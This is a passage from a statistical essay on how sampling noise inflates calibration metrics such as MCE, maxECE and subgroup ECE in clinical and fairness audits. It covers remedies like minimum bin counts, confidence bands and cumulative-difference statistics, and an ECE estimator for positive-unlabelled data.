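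MCE is the largest of these noisy gaps. If the bins are equally noisy and the gaps roughly normal, the absolute gap in one bin averages 0.80 standard deviations, the largest of ten averages 1.88, and the largest of a hundred about 2.75. This average grows slowly with the number of bins $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$. But splitting the same sample into more bins also leaves fewer cases in each, which increases the standard deviation of each gap in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

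When bins differ in size, the maximum usually comes from one of the smallest, because the noise in a bin of $k$ cases is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. ECE is much less affected because it multiplies each gap by the bin's share of the sample, $k/n$. Each bin's noise therefore contributes an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k}/n$, which shrinks as the bin gets smaller.

### Is the worst range really that wrong?

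A hypothetical subgroup of 308 patients shows how much calibration error noise alone could produce in an audit like KAISEN. Low scores are common and high scores are rare, as in most clinical risk models. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, and its average score is 0.24, which is within the benchmark's range of outcome rates.

| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
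|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 70 | 45 | 30 | 22 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Over repeated samples, this predictor's ECE averages about 0.05 and its MCE about 0.24. The MCE is about five times the ECE, the same ratio as in KAISEN, even though this predictor is perfectly calibrated. Spreading the same patients evenly over the ten bins would lower the average MCE to about 0.14.

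A calibrated predictor can produce a ratio of five, so that ratio is not evidence that a range of scores is badly wrong. This doesn't mean that KAISEN's models were calibrated. Both of its averages are higher than the ones here, its subgroups vary in size, and the researchers deliberately built in some errors.

Part of the conclusion is true by arithmetic, since MCE can never be below ECE. The stronger claim, that predictions in the worst range are badly wrong, requires comparing the reported MCE with what noise alone would produce. The resampling test for ECE works here too, and if the simulated values average well below 0.341, the difference is evidence of real miscalibration. The code is public, so the test would be easy to run.

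Roy and colleagues also found that MCE and ECE rank the attributes differently, with a rank correlation of 0.65, and warn that an audit that relies on ECE may focus on the wrong attribute. Noise would cause some disagreement between the rankings, because an attribute that splits the patients into many small subgroups has fewer patients per bin, which tends to raise its MCE even when calibration is good. The researchers checked that the choice of bins had little effect on ECE. Bins with equal numbers of patients gave a mean of 0.076 instead of 0.069 and almost the same ranking. They report no such check for MCE.

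Elsewhere in the audit, they are much more careful about small samples. When they compare error rates between subgroups, they divide each difference by the smallest difference that the sample could reliably detect. By that standard, 12 of the 15 attributes had too few patients to reliably detect a difference of the size observed. They recommend that every audit publish this detection limit next to its results, and a similar limit would be just as useful for MCE.

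### The same model with different bins

In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of bins matters. They fitted a logistic model to simulated data in which half the cases were positive, then tested it on two sets of 6,000 cases. In the first set, half the cases were again positive, so the model was well calibrated. In the second, only 40% were positive, so the model's scores were about ten percentage points too high.

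| Equal-width bins | ECE, calibrated | MCE, calibrated | ECE, miscalibrated | MCE, miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.877 | 0.142 | 0.877 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.877 | 0.099 | 0.877 |
| 50 | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.097 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

With 100 bins or more, MCE is 0.877 for both the calibrated and the miscalibrated model, so it cannot distinguish between them. With 50 bins, MCE is slightly higher for the calibrated model. Once there are 100 bins or fewer, ECE barely changes for the miscalibrated model, but it falls from 0.114 to 0.002 for the calibrated one. ECE is therefore more stable than MCE only when the model is miscalibrated.

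A larger sample doesn't reliably improve the MCE estimate, because it also brings new stray cases in otherwise empty bins. With ten bins, the calibrated model's MCE was 0.10 on 6,000 cases, 0.90 on 30,000 and 0.09 on 60,000. The 0.90 almost certainly comes from a bin with a single case whose outcome went against its score. One such case in 30,000 adds only 0.00003 to the ECE, which was 0.004 for that sample. With ten bins holding equal numbers of cases, the same sample had an MCE of 0.016.

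The choice of bins can also reverse a comparison between models. Matsubara and colleagues measured how well calibrated five image classifiers were at telling dogs from everything else in 50,000 images. AlexNet was the best calibrated of the five by MCE with equal-width bins, but the worst by MCE with equal-sized bins and by ECE.

### Decisions that depend on one range of scores

The worst range still matters. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests MCE for risk-averse applications, as Guo and colleagues did in 2017. Roy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where doctors may use a predicted risk of death to decide who gets more treatment and when to discuss its goals with families. If the model overstates high risks for one group, those patients may lose care that would have helped them. For this task, Roy and colleagues recommend looking first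 at each subgroup's ECE and then at its MCE. For sepsis and readmission alerts, they prioritize the rate of missed cases.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but does need to know whether a patient's risk is above the 80% threshold for immediate attention.

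If the threshold is known in advance, the audit can measure the gap among the patients above it instead of taking a maximum over all bins. The estimate then has the noise of only one bin. With 100 patients scored just above 0.8, the standard deviation of the measured gap is about 0.04. A search over all bins makes more sense when the range that will matter is unknown, and the remedies below are for that case.

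### Minimum counts and equal-sized bins

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of cases per bin. Keeping the standard deviation of every gap below 0.05 takes up to 100 cases per bin, and the largest of ten such gaps still averages up to 0.09 for a calibrated predictor. KAISEN's median subgroup could fill only three bins of that size. Silently dropping bins below the minimum would often remove the patients with the highest scores, so it is better to merge those bins with their neighbors or list them as untested.

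Matsubara and colleagues choose their bins by merging neighboring cases until the observed frequencies rise with the score, subject to a minimum and maximum size. They set the minimum at one twentieth of the sample, which works for their 6,000 test cases because each bin has at least 300. In a subgroup of 308 patients, the same rule would allow bins of 15. The observed frequency in a bin that small can have a standard deviation of up to 0.13, so the minimum should be a fixed number of cases rather than a fraction of the sample.

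They also propose *test-based calibration error*, the percentage of predictions that a statistical test rejects given the labels in their bin. The test can reject very little in a bin with few labels, so thin bins don't inflate the result. But small samples also hide errors. For the miscalibrated model above, the test rejected 96% of the predictions with 6,000 cases but only 14% with 600.

Putting an equal number of cases in each bin also prevents nearly empty bins, as *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) points out. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) prove guarantees for a recalibration method that uses such bins and replaces each score with the outcome frequency observed in its bin. Their guarantees hold even when the same data are used to set the bin boundaries and estimate the frequencies. Earlier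 guarantees required splitting the data, which noticeably worsened results on a dataset of credit defaults.

The drawback of using bins with equal numbers of patients to audit an existing model is that the bins are wide where scores are sparse. In the made-up subgroup, the top bin would hold about 31 patients with scores from 0.55 to 0.95. If an error affected only the seven patients above 0.8, their results would be averaged with those of the other 24.

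### Confidence bands

Another option is to keep the thin bins and report a confidence interval for each. If four out of five patients in a bin are positive, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 28% to 99%. A score of 0.95 lies inside that interval, so the gap of 0.15 is no evidence that the predictor is miscalibrated. With ten bins, intervals at the 99.5% level will all contain their true frequencies in at least 95% of samples. This correction matters because the worst bin, which determines MCE, is selected using the same data.

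*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for constructing a confidence band around the whole calibration curve without choosing bins. The method assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and computes confidence limits for the frequency in every run of consecutive cases. Because the frequency never falls, a run's upper limit also holds for all scores below the run, and its lower limit for all scores above it. After correcting for the number of runs, the method keeps the tightest limits at each score.

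Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the band needs at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow, which is about 16 times the size of KAISEN's median subgroup. On large samples, the band can support the claim that a model is calibrated well enough, which an ordinary test can't do. They fitted three models that predict low birth weight and tested them on a million US births. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three with p-values near zero. For the first model, however, the band included perfect calibration at every score and was narrow where most of the predictions lay. When that model predicted a 5% risk, the band put the true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%.

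The third model made few predictions between 5% and 20%, and its band was wide there. MCE would have been whatever gap those few cases happened to produce.

### Cumulative differences

The last remedy does away with bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, sort the cases by score and add up the differences between label and score:

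$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-p_j), \qquad C_0=0.$$

A plot of $C_k$ against $k/n$ rises where the scores are too low, falls where they are too high and stays roughly flat where they are right. The slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration there. The summary statistic, ECCE-R, is the highest value of $C_k$ minus the lowest. This equals the largest absolute residual moment over any range of scores, so ECCE-R still measures the worst range, but it weights each range's average miscalibration by the range's share of the sample.

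That weighting keeps the noise small. For a calibrated predictor and a large sample, ECCE-R averages about $1.60\,\sigma_n$, where

$$\sigma_n^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^n p_j(1-p_j)\le\frac{1}{4n}.$$

The average is therefore at most about $0.80/\sqrt{n}$, which in the made-up subgroup would be about 0.03, compared with 0.24 for MCE. There is also no number of bins to choose. Dividing ECCE-R by $\sigma_n$ also gives a p-value, because the distribution of the result is known for large samples, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains.

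Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier. Binned calibration errors varied greatly with the number of bins for individual classes, which had about 1,300 images each, but were fairly stable for all 1.28 million images together. The cumulative plot also showed that the classifier was well calibrated for the third of images with scores of 0.97 or higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary ECE because their binned errors weight each bin by its width instead of its number of cases, which gives bins with few cases more influence.

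Later work has extended the statistic to subgroups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses it under its older name, the Kuiper metric. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), on language models that grade answers, divides each group's ECCE-R by its noise and uses the largest result as its multicalibration error.

Rossellini and colleagues study the population version of ECCE-R, which they call *cutoff calibration error*, and connect it to decisions. Suppose a doctor treats everyone who scores above a threshold that reflects the relative harms of overtreatment and missed cases. If the cutoff error is $\delta$, no adjustment of the scores that preserves their order can reduce the expected loss by more than $2\delta$, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. ECE gives a guarantee that covers any adjustment of the scores, but it is much harder to estimate. *Testable and Actionable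 Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that cutoff error no longer tracks the avoidable loss when the best adjustment would change the order of the scores.

A small cutoff error also limits the average gap in any one range. If the range contains a share $s$ of the cases, the gap is at most $\delta/s$. With $\delta=0.03$, the limit is 0.09 for a range with a third of the patients. For the seven patients above 0.8 in the made-up subgroup, the limit exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. If decisions depend on those patients, the audit needs more patients in that range.

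## The worst subgroup: maxECE when every label is known

maxECE requires dividing a test set into both subgroups and score bins, and each division leaves fewer cases for each estimate. Hansen and colleagues built a benchmark for subgroup calibration in 2024, and Futami and Ishida reused its subgroups and models two years later. Small samples affect the benchmark's results, but weak labels don't, because its labels are treated as clean.

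### The benchmark

Hansen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training already produces predictors that are calibrated on every subgroup. They used five tabular datasets, two of images and two of text. The tabular tasks are:

- **ACSIncome:** whether a Californian adult earns more than $50,000 (195,665 people)
- **HMDA:** whether a lender in Texas accepts a mortgage application (114,185 applications)
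- **Bank Marketing:** whether a client signs up for a deposit after a phone call (45,211 calls)
- **CreditDefault:** whether a Taiwanese cardholder defaults (30,000 people)
- **MEPS:** whether a household in a US health survey makes at least ten medical visits (11,079 records)

Each dataset has a fixed list of 9 to 18 overlapping subgroups. In the tabular data, the subgroups come from attributes such as race, sex, age and education, and some combine two, such as Black women. A fifth of each dataset serves as the test set.

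Besides ECE with ten equal-width bins, the researchers computed *smoothed ECE* (smECE), which averages errors over neighboring scores and so needs no bins. They reported both measures for the worst subgroup.

They compared ordinary training with two kinds of correction, standard recalibration and a multicalibration algorithm. Standard recalibration, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The original multicalibration algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, repeatedly finds a cell where the average prediction and the average label disagree and shifts the scores in that cell.

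After more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms, Hansen and colleagues concluded that models with good overall calibration tend to have good subgroup calibration too. On tabular data, the algorithms gave small neural networks no statistically significant improvement. They helped naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs), often by 0.05 or more, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. On images and text, the original algorithm lowered the worst subgroup's error in five of six experiments, in some cases by half or more.

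The SVM result is partly an artifact. The researchers used the SVM's yes-or-no outputs as probabilities of 1 and 0, and the ECE of such a predictor is its error rate. On MEPS, for example, the SVM had an accuracy of 0.857 and therefore an ECE of 0.143, which almost any recalibration would improve.

### Why small subgroups have high ECE

The MEPS test set has about 2,200 cases. A subgroup with 2% of them would have 44 people, or four or five per bin. For a perfectly calibrated predictor with uniform scores, the bias formula for ECE gives an average of

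$$0.313\sqrt{\frac{10}{44}} \approx 0.15$$

in this subgroup, compared with 0.02 in the whole test set. The subgroup's residual moments are tiny, with absolute values that add up to only about 0.003. But maxECE divides that sum by the subgroup's share of the data, 0.02, which turns it into 0.15.

With ten bins, the formula comes to roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a subgroup of $n$ test cases. Uniform scores are close to the noisiest case, since no other distribution over the ten bins raises the average by more than about 4%. Scores that cluster near 0, as they do for many people in MEPS, produce less noise.

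The 44 people are hypothetical, but the benchmark has subgroups of about that size. The smallest subgroup on the main MEPS list has about 141 test cases. Hansen and colleagues also checked their findings on a second list, which includes a subgroup of 124 people defined by pregnancy status. About 25 of them would be in the test set. With so few people, noise alone could produce an ECE of almost 0.2.

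Taking the maximum raises the result further. In a subgroup of 44, a calibrated predictor's ECE varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If a dataset had ten separate subgroups of that size, the highest of their ten ECEs would average about 0.21, even though the predictor is calibrated in all ten. The increase is smaller when subgroups overlap, because their sampling errors are then correlated. When subgroups differ in size, the maximum tends to come from one of the smallest, as it does with bins.

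### How much of the reported error could be noise

Futami and Ishida trained the same six kinds of tabular model. When both training and evaluation used clean labels, with no recalibration, they got these averages over ten seeds on ACSIncome:

| Model | ECE | maxECE | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.0096 | 0.054 | 0.0016 |
| Neural network | 0.0130 | 0.063 | 0.0018 |
| Decision tree | 0.0248 | 0.074 | 0.0037 |
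| Logistic regression | 0.0093 | 0.076 | 0.0031 |
| SVM | 0.0312 | 0.082 | 0.0050 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.1173 | 0.166 | 0.0190 |

Logistic regression has the lowest ECE of the six, but its maxECE is eight times as high. On CreditDefault its ECE was 0.0123 and its maxECE 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.034 across seeds. Depending on the size of the subgroups, this could mean that the model is well calibrated for most people and poorly calibrated for a minority.

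Hansen and colleagues list those sizes and report similar results for logistic regression. The noise column below gives the average ECE that a calibrated predictor with uniform scores would have in the smallest subgroup.

| Dataset | Smallest subgroup | Test cases | Noise | maxECE | Worst-group smECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreditDefault | Married, over 60 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| MEPS | Poverty category 2 | 141 | 0.08 | 0.106 | 0.083 |
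| HMDA | Native American or Alaskan | 204 | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| ACSIncome | American Indian | 259 | 0.06 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Bank Marketing | Entrepreneurs | 297 | 0.06 | 0.062 | 0.053 |

On CreditDefault, noise could explain all of the maxECE. Assuming uniform scores overstates the noise somewhat, because 27% of the married people over 60 default and most of their scores are probably low. But with a made-up but plausible set of low scores, a calibrated predictor's ECE in this subgroup would still average about 0.13, which is above both reported values of maxECE.

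The variation between runs also suggests that small bins are responsible. Every run used the same test set, and therefore the same 45 people. Across five training splits, the standard deviation was 0.026 for maxECE but only 0.002 for worst-group smECE. A likely reason is that retraining moves a few people across a bin boundary, which changes binned ECE a lot when bins hold only a handful of people but barely affects a measure without bins.

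On HMDA, by contrast, smoothing hardly changes the result, though it would largely cancel random errors in neighboring bins. The original multicalibration algorithm also lowered maxECE from 0.103 to 0.043. So logistic regression probably gives at least one group of mortgage applicants scores that are consistently too high or too low.

ACSIncome falls in between. The random forest's maxECE of 0.054 is about what noise would produce among the 259 American Indians, so it isn't evidence of miscalibration. Even logistic regression's 0.076 is only about one standard deviation above the level expected from noise.

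MC is more informative here. In a cell of 2,000 test cases with scores near 0.5, a calibrated predictor's residual moment has a standard deviation of about 0.0006. Logistic regression's MC of 0.0031 is more than five times that, which is too large to be explained by taking the maximum over 100 cells. The model is therefore miscalibrated for some large group, whether or not it is also miscalibrated for small ones.

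The resampling test for ECE would also check maxECE directly. Its simulated values would reflect the actual subgroup sizes and overlaps as well as the effect of taking the maximum.

### What this means for the benchmark's main finding

If a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a maxECE of 0.06 or 0.08, a correction can't show much improvement on a predictor that scores 0.10. Hansen and colleagues found little benefit from multicalibration on tabular data, where the smallest subgroups have 45 to 297 test cases, and clearer benefits on images and text, where every listed subgroup has at least 450. They suggest that multicalibration algorithms need a lot of data to work well, which may be true, but larger test sets also make improvements easier to see.

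Noise can also distort the choice between predictors. A predictor that gives everyone in a subgroup nearly the same score uses only one or two bins, so its ECE includes less noise. For the 45 people in CreditDefault, a calibrated predictor that used a single bin would have an average ECE of about 0.05 instead of 0.13.

This may have helped the original multicalibration algorithm on CreditDefault. Hansen and colleagues selected its settings by worst-group smECE on validation data. The selected version had a maxECE of 0.057, about half the neural network's 0.116, but its accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 81.9% for the neural network and about 78% for predicting that nobody defaults. The algorithm's results are identical for all six base models, which suggests that the selected setting used all the training data for the correction. In that setting, the base model is a constant score of one half.

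### Errors that MC barely registers

MC avoids most of this noise, but it can hide poor calibration in a small group. American Indians make up 0.66% of ACSIncome. Suppose their scores were spread evenly over the ten bins and all 30 percentage points too low. Each of their cells would have a moment of about 0.0002, while logistic regression's MC is 0.0031. Their error would have to be about fifteen times as large to determine the maximum, which is impossible because no gap can exceed 1.

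This affects recalibration as well as reporting. Futami and Ishida's multicalibration algorithm stops once no cell's moment exceeds 0.005. With clean labels, logistic regression on ACSIncome already met that condition, so the algorithm left its calibration errors unchanged, including the maxECE of 0.076.

The two measures can also rank corrections differently. For naive Bayes on ACSIncome, again with clean labels, the results were:

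| Correction | ECE | maxECE | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.0190 |
| Multicalibration algorithm | 0.063 | 0.122 | 0.0046 |
| Platt scaling | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.0063 |

The multicalibration algorithm does best on MC, which it is designed to reduce, and Platt scaling does best on the other two. The differences are several times the standard deviations across seeds. An auditor who cares about the average error within the worst subgroup would choose Platt scaling here. MC is more useful for checking whether any one cell contributes a large error to the whole population.

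### Minimum sizes, and who falls below them

Researchers usually control the noise by leaving out small subgroups. Hansen and colleagues required each subgroup to make up at least 0.5% of its dataset. They considered this a compromise because algorithms tend to overfit smaller groups, while using only large groups would guarantee little more than ordinary calibration.

A percentage is an awkward minimum size for subgroups, as it is for bins. In MEPS, 0.5% is 55 people, about 11 of them in the test set. In ACSIncome, it is 978 people, 196 of them in the test set. A 0.5% minimum would therefore include a MEPS subgroup with 11 test cases and exclude an ACSIncome subgroup with 190, even though the ECE of the larger subgroup would be far more reliable.

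Groups defined by combinations of attributes are the first to fall below the size limit. American Indians are just numerous enough to qualify in ACSIncome, but American Indian women, presumably about half that number, are not. Black women, at 2.2%, do qualify. An audit may therefore omit the people whose membership in two minorities exposes them most to error.

Futami and Ishida's formula for maxECE includes an adjustable minimum subgroup share, which affects how to read their results. With a minimum of 1%, American Indians would be excluded, and the smallest remaining subgroup on the printed list would be Black women, with about 870 test cases. Noise for that subgroup would average only about 0.03, so the random forest's maxECE of 0.054 would be evidence of a real error.

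For their multicalibration algorithm, they do set a minimum cell size of 1% of the data. A subgroup with evenly spread scores then needs about 10% of the data before the algorithm corrects any of its cells. In ACSIncome, that could exclude Black, multiracial and older people, although a cell can still qualify if enough of a subgroup's scores fall in one bin. In their runs of the original algorithm, Hansen and colleagues instead set the minimum at between 0.125% and 1% of the cell's own subgroup, so no subgroup was excluded just for being a small share of the data. But the algorithm could then adjust scores based on very few people.

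A fixed minimum number of test cases would treat datasets consistently, but it wouldn't supply the data missing for small subgroups. With ten bins and uniform scores, reducing the noise in a subgroup's ECE to 0.02 takes about 2,500 test cases from that subgroup. Getting that many American Indians in ACSIncome by random sampling would require a test set of about 380,000 people, nearly twice the entire dataset. Collecting extra cases from the subgroup itself would require far fewer people.

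### How many samples multicalibration needs

Learning a predictor with low error on every subgroup also takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* measures a subgroup's error as its ECE multiplied by its share of the population, and shows that a learner needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to get the largest such error down to $\varepsilon$. Ordinary calibration takes only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because the learner can make the same prediction for everyone and only has to estimate the overall rate of positives. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many samples for multicalibration and four times as many for calibration.

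The cube comes from a family of hard cases with about $1/\varepsilon$ different kinds of input. The subgroups are chosen so that a predictor can have low multicalibration error only if it estimates the frequency for nearly every kind of input to within about $\varepsilon$. Each estimate takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, so all of them together take about $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

This result applies when the list of subgroups may grow as the target error shrinks. For a fixed list of $k$ subgroups, the rate returns to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because people can have at most $2^k$ combinations of memberships and a learner can estimate the frequency for each combination. The $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate is the relevant one for the benchmark, although the constant can be large. Fourteen subgroups, the number in MEPS, can form up to 16,384 combinations, which is more than the number of records, but MEPS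 has far fewer combinations because many of its subgroups, such as the age bands, exclude each other.

Neither rate includes the division by subgroup share that maxECE requires. Hansen and colleagues note that the known bounds for that stricter goal are inversely proportional to the smallest subgroup's share.

### When checking is harder than learning

The multicalibration error of a given predictor is easy to compute when the list of subgroups is short. MEPS has 14 subgroups and ten bins, so there are only 140 cells to add up. But an auditor may want to check every subgroup that a simple rule could describe, such as a small decision tree over the patients' attributes. There may be far too many of these subgroups to list, in which case the auditor needs a search procedure that takes weighted cases and returns the rule whose selected cases have the highest total weight.

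*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that even a fast search procedure of this kind may not be enough to find the worst subgroup. ECE sums absolute values, and a subgroup's errors may be positive at some scores and negative at others, so the search works only after the auditor has fixed a sign for each score. A predictor with $m$ distinct scores has $2^m$ sign patterns, and trying them all takes 1,024 searches for ten scores and more than a million for twenty.

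Okoroafor shows that even approximating the error to within a small constant factor can be NP-hard, so a much faster method is unlikely to exist for every class of subgroups. Yet a learner with the same search procedure can produce a multicalibrated predictor in polynomial time. This is possible because the learner can choose a predictor that suits the method instead of having to evaluate a given one, as an auditor does.

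The obstacle is computation, since an auditor with unlimited computing time could estimate the error from a moderate number of samples. The obstacle also disappears under a stricter measure, *swap* multicalibration error, which is defined using the worst subgroup for each score separately. The auditor can then check the two signs one score at a time, with $2m$ searches instead of $2^m$, or 40 searches for a predictor with twenty scores. However, estimating the stricter measure requires more samples, and the worst subgroup may be different at every score.

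## Estimating ECE from positive and unlabelled examples

Medical records usually show which patients have been diagnosed with diabetes, but not which of the others have it undiagnosed. In such *positive-unlabelled* (PU) data, some positives are known and every other case has no label. *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama, 2026) presents the first ECE estimator for PU data. The estimator needs the class prior, the share of positive cases in the target population, and assumes that the known positives are a random draw from all positives.

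### Counting unlabelled cases as negative

A made-up clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 have diabetes. A perfectly calibrated predictor gives each patient one of three scores. Doctors have diagnosed half of the patients with diabetes, and the chance of a diagnosis didn't depend on the score.

| Score | Patients | With diabetes | Diagnosed | Diagnosed as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
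| 0.05 | 6,000 | 300 | 150 | 2.5% |
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 900 | 450 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 40% |

If an auditor counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, every score looks twice as high as it should be. The bins are missing 1,000 positives in total, so the estimated ECE is 1,000/10,000, or 0.10, although the true ECE is zero. The error would be the same at a larger clinic with the same diagnosis rate.

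This estimate also makes a worse-calibrated predictor look better. Halving all the scores would lower the estimated ECE to zero but raise the true ECE to 0.10. Recalibrating on these labels would roughly halve the scores, so patients with an 80% risk would get a score of about 0.40.

Other performance measures have the same problem. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) illustrates it for the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Its example has three known positives and five unlabelled cases, one of which is actually positive. A classifier that correctly ranks that case highly seems to make a mistake.

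### The corrected residual moment

ECE needs only the number of positives in each bin, not the individual labels. Write $\pi$ for the class prior. In the population, the residual moment of bin $b$ is

$$m_b = P(Y=1,\ Z\in b) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Z\,\mathbf 1\{Z\in b\}\bigr].$$

The second term is the average over all cases of the score, counted as zero outside the bin. It contains no labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The first term is the share of the population that is both positive and in the bin, which we can split into two factors:

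$$m_b = \pi\,P(Z\in b \mid Y=1) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Z\,\mathbf 1\{Z\in b\}\bigr].$$

The known positives show what share of positives falls in the bin. With $n_+$ known positives, of which $n_{+,b}$ fall in the bin, and $n_u$ unlabelled cases with scores $p_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat m_b = \pi\,\frac{n_{+,b}}{n_+} - \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j\in b} p_j,$$

and the estimated ECE is the sum of the absolute values. Kiryo and colleagues derived their estimator by applying Bayes' rule within each bin. Futami and Ishida later obtained the same correction from a more general rule that covers several kinds of weak label.

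In the clinic, 400 of the 1,000 diagnosed patients score 0.80, so the first term for that bin is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A tenth of all patients have that score, so the second term is 0.1 × 0.8, also 0.08. The moment is zero, as it should be, in this bin and the other two. The auditor still doesn't know which of the 600 high-scoring patients without a diagnosis are ill.

The "unlabelled" cases in this formula must represent the whole population, including people with a diagnosis. If the clinic keeps its diagnosed patients in a separate register and the auditor uses only the other 9,000, the pool contains too few high scores, and the calibrated predictor appears to have an ECE of 0.034. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) removes the same bias from the training of PU classifiers by adding the known positives back to the unlabelled set, which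 also works here.

### How close the estimate gets

Kiryo and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds on the estimator's bias. With the best bin size, the estimate converges at the same rate as ordinary ECE with clean labels, which is $n^{-1/3}$ in Futami and Fujisawa's analysis. On synthetic and benchmark data, the estimator performed comparably to the ordinary one.

I find the result encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the estimates would work in a clinic. A comparison with clean labels requires datasets in which every label is known. Researchers hide the labels themselves, so they can draw the known positives at random and calculate the prior exactly, which a clinic can't do.

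Equal rates also leave room for different constants. Futami and Ishida's error bound for PU data shows where the extra error comes from. It covers any finite list of weights on the $M$ bins, including the $2^M$ patterns of +1 and −1 that give binned ECE. With a correct prior, it follows that the sampling error of the binned estimate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}\right)\sqrt{2\left(M\ln 2+\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

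With ten bins, a prior of 0.2 and 10,000 cases in each sample, the error is at most 0.057 with 95% probability. A similar bound by Hanada and Futami gives 0.046 for 10,000 clean labels. Typical errors are much smaller than either bound.

The prior multiplies the error from the known positives, so rare conditions need fewer of them. With 500 known positives and 10,000 unlabelled cases, the bound is 0.052 if 2% of the population is positive and 0.090 if 20% is.

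### Labels and scores from different people

The corrected estimate can be much noisier than the ordinary one even when the prior is exact. Suppose that half the population is positive and that a calibrated predictor gives 10% of cases a score of 0.9. A clean sample of 1,000 cases would have about 100 in this bin. If it has 110 instead, the sum of the scores rises by 9 and the number of positives also rises by about 9. The two changes cancel, leaving only the randomness of the labels.

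With PU data, 110 unlabelled cases in the bin would also raise the sum of the scores by 9. But the positives come from a different sample, which fluctuates independently of the extra ten cases, so the increase doesn't cancel.

To calculate the effect, let $s$ be the bin's share of cases, $z$ their score and $n$ the size of each sample. The variance of the clean moment is $s\,z(1-z)/n$. For PU data, the variances of the two terms add up. By calibration, the share of positives that fall in the bin is $q = sz/\pi$, so the variance is

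$$\frac{\pi^2 q(1-q) + z^2 s(1-s)}{n} = \frac{sz\,(\pi + z - 2sz)}{n}.$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.0369 + 0.0729 = 0.1098, compared with 0.009 for clean labels. For $n = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.0105 instead of 0.0030, about 3.5 times as large. Matching the clean estimate's precision in this bin would take about twelve times as many cases in each sample.

Unlabelled cases are usually easy to collect, and an unlimited supply would remove the second part of the variance. With 1,000 known positives, the standard deviation would then be about twice that of the clean estimate. An unlimited supply of known positives would help less, because the 1,000 unlabelled cases alone produce a standard deviation 2.8 times that of the clean estimate.

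If the bin's score is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the corrected moment is about 20% *less* noisy than the clean one. A clean sample of 1,000 would contain only about 500 positives, whereas the PU data include 1,000, and at low scores the extra positives reduce the noise more than the lost cancellation increases it.

High scores contribute most of the total. For the calibrated predictor with evenly spread scores, the average ten-bin ECE estimate would rise from 0.031 with 1,000 clean labels to about 0.052 with 1,000 known positives and 1,000 unlabelled cases.

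The resampling test for ECE needs a small change because there are no complete labels to redraw. If a predictor is calibrated, a case with a score of 0.8 is four times as likely to be positive as one with a score of 0.2. An auditor can therefore simulate the positives by drawing from the unlabelled scores with probability proportional to the score, and the unlabelled sample by drawing from the same scores with equal probability. The simulation uses the mean score as the prior, since the two are equal for a calibrated predictor.

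These calculations assume that the known positives and the unlabelled pool are separate samples. If the pool includes the known positives, some of the cancellation still occurs. In the extreme case where every positive is known and the prior is set to their share of the pool, the corrected estimate equals the ordinary one.

### The effect of a wrong prior

More data reduce noise, but they don't reduce the error from a wrong prior. If the auditor uses $\pi + d$ instead of $\pi$, then the bin's moment shifts by

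$$d\,P(Z\in b\mid Y=1),$$

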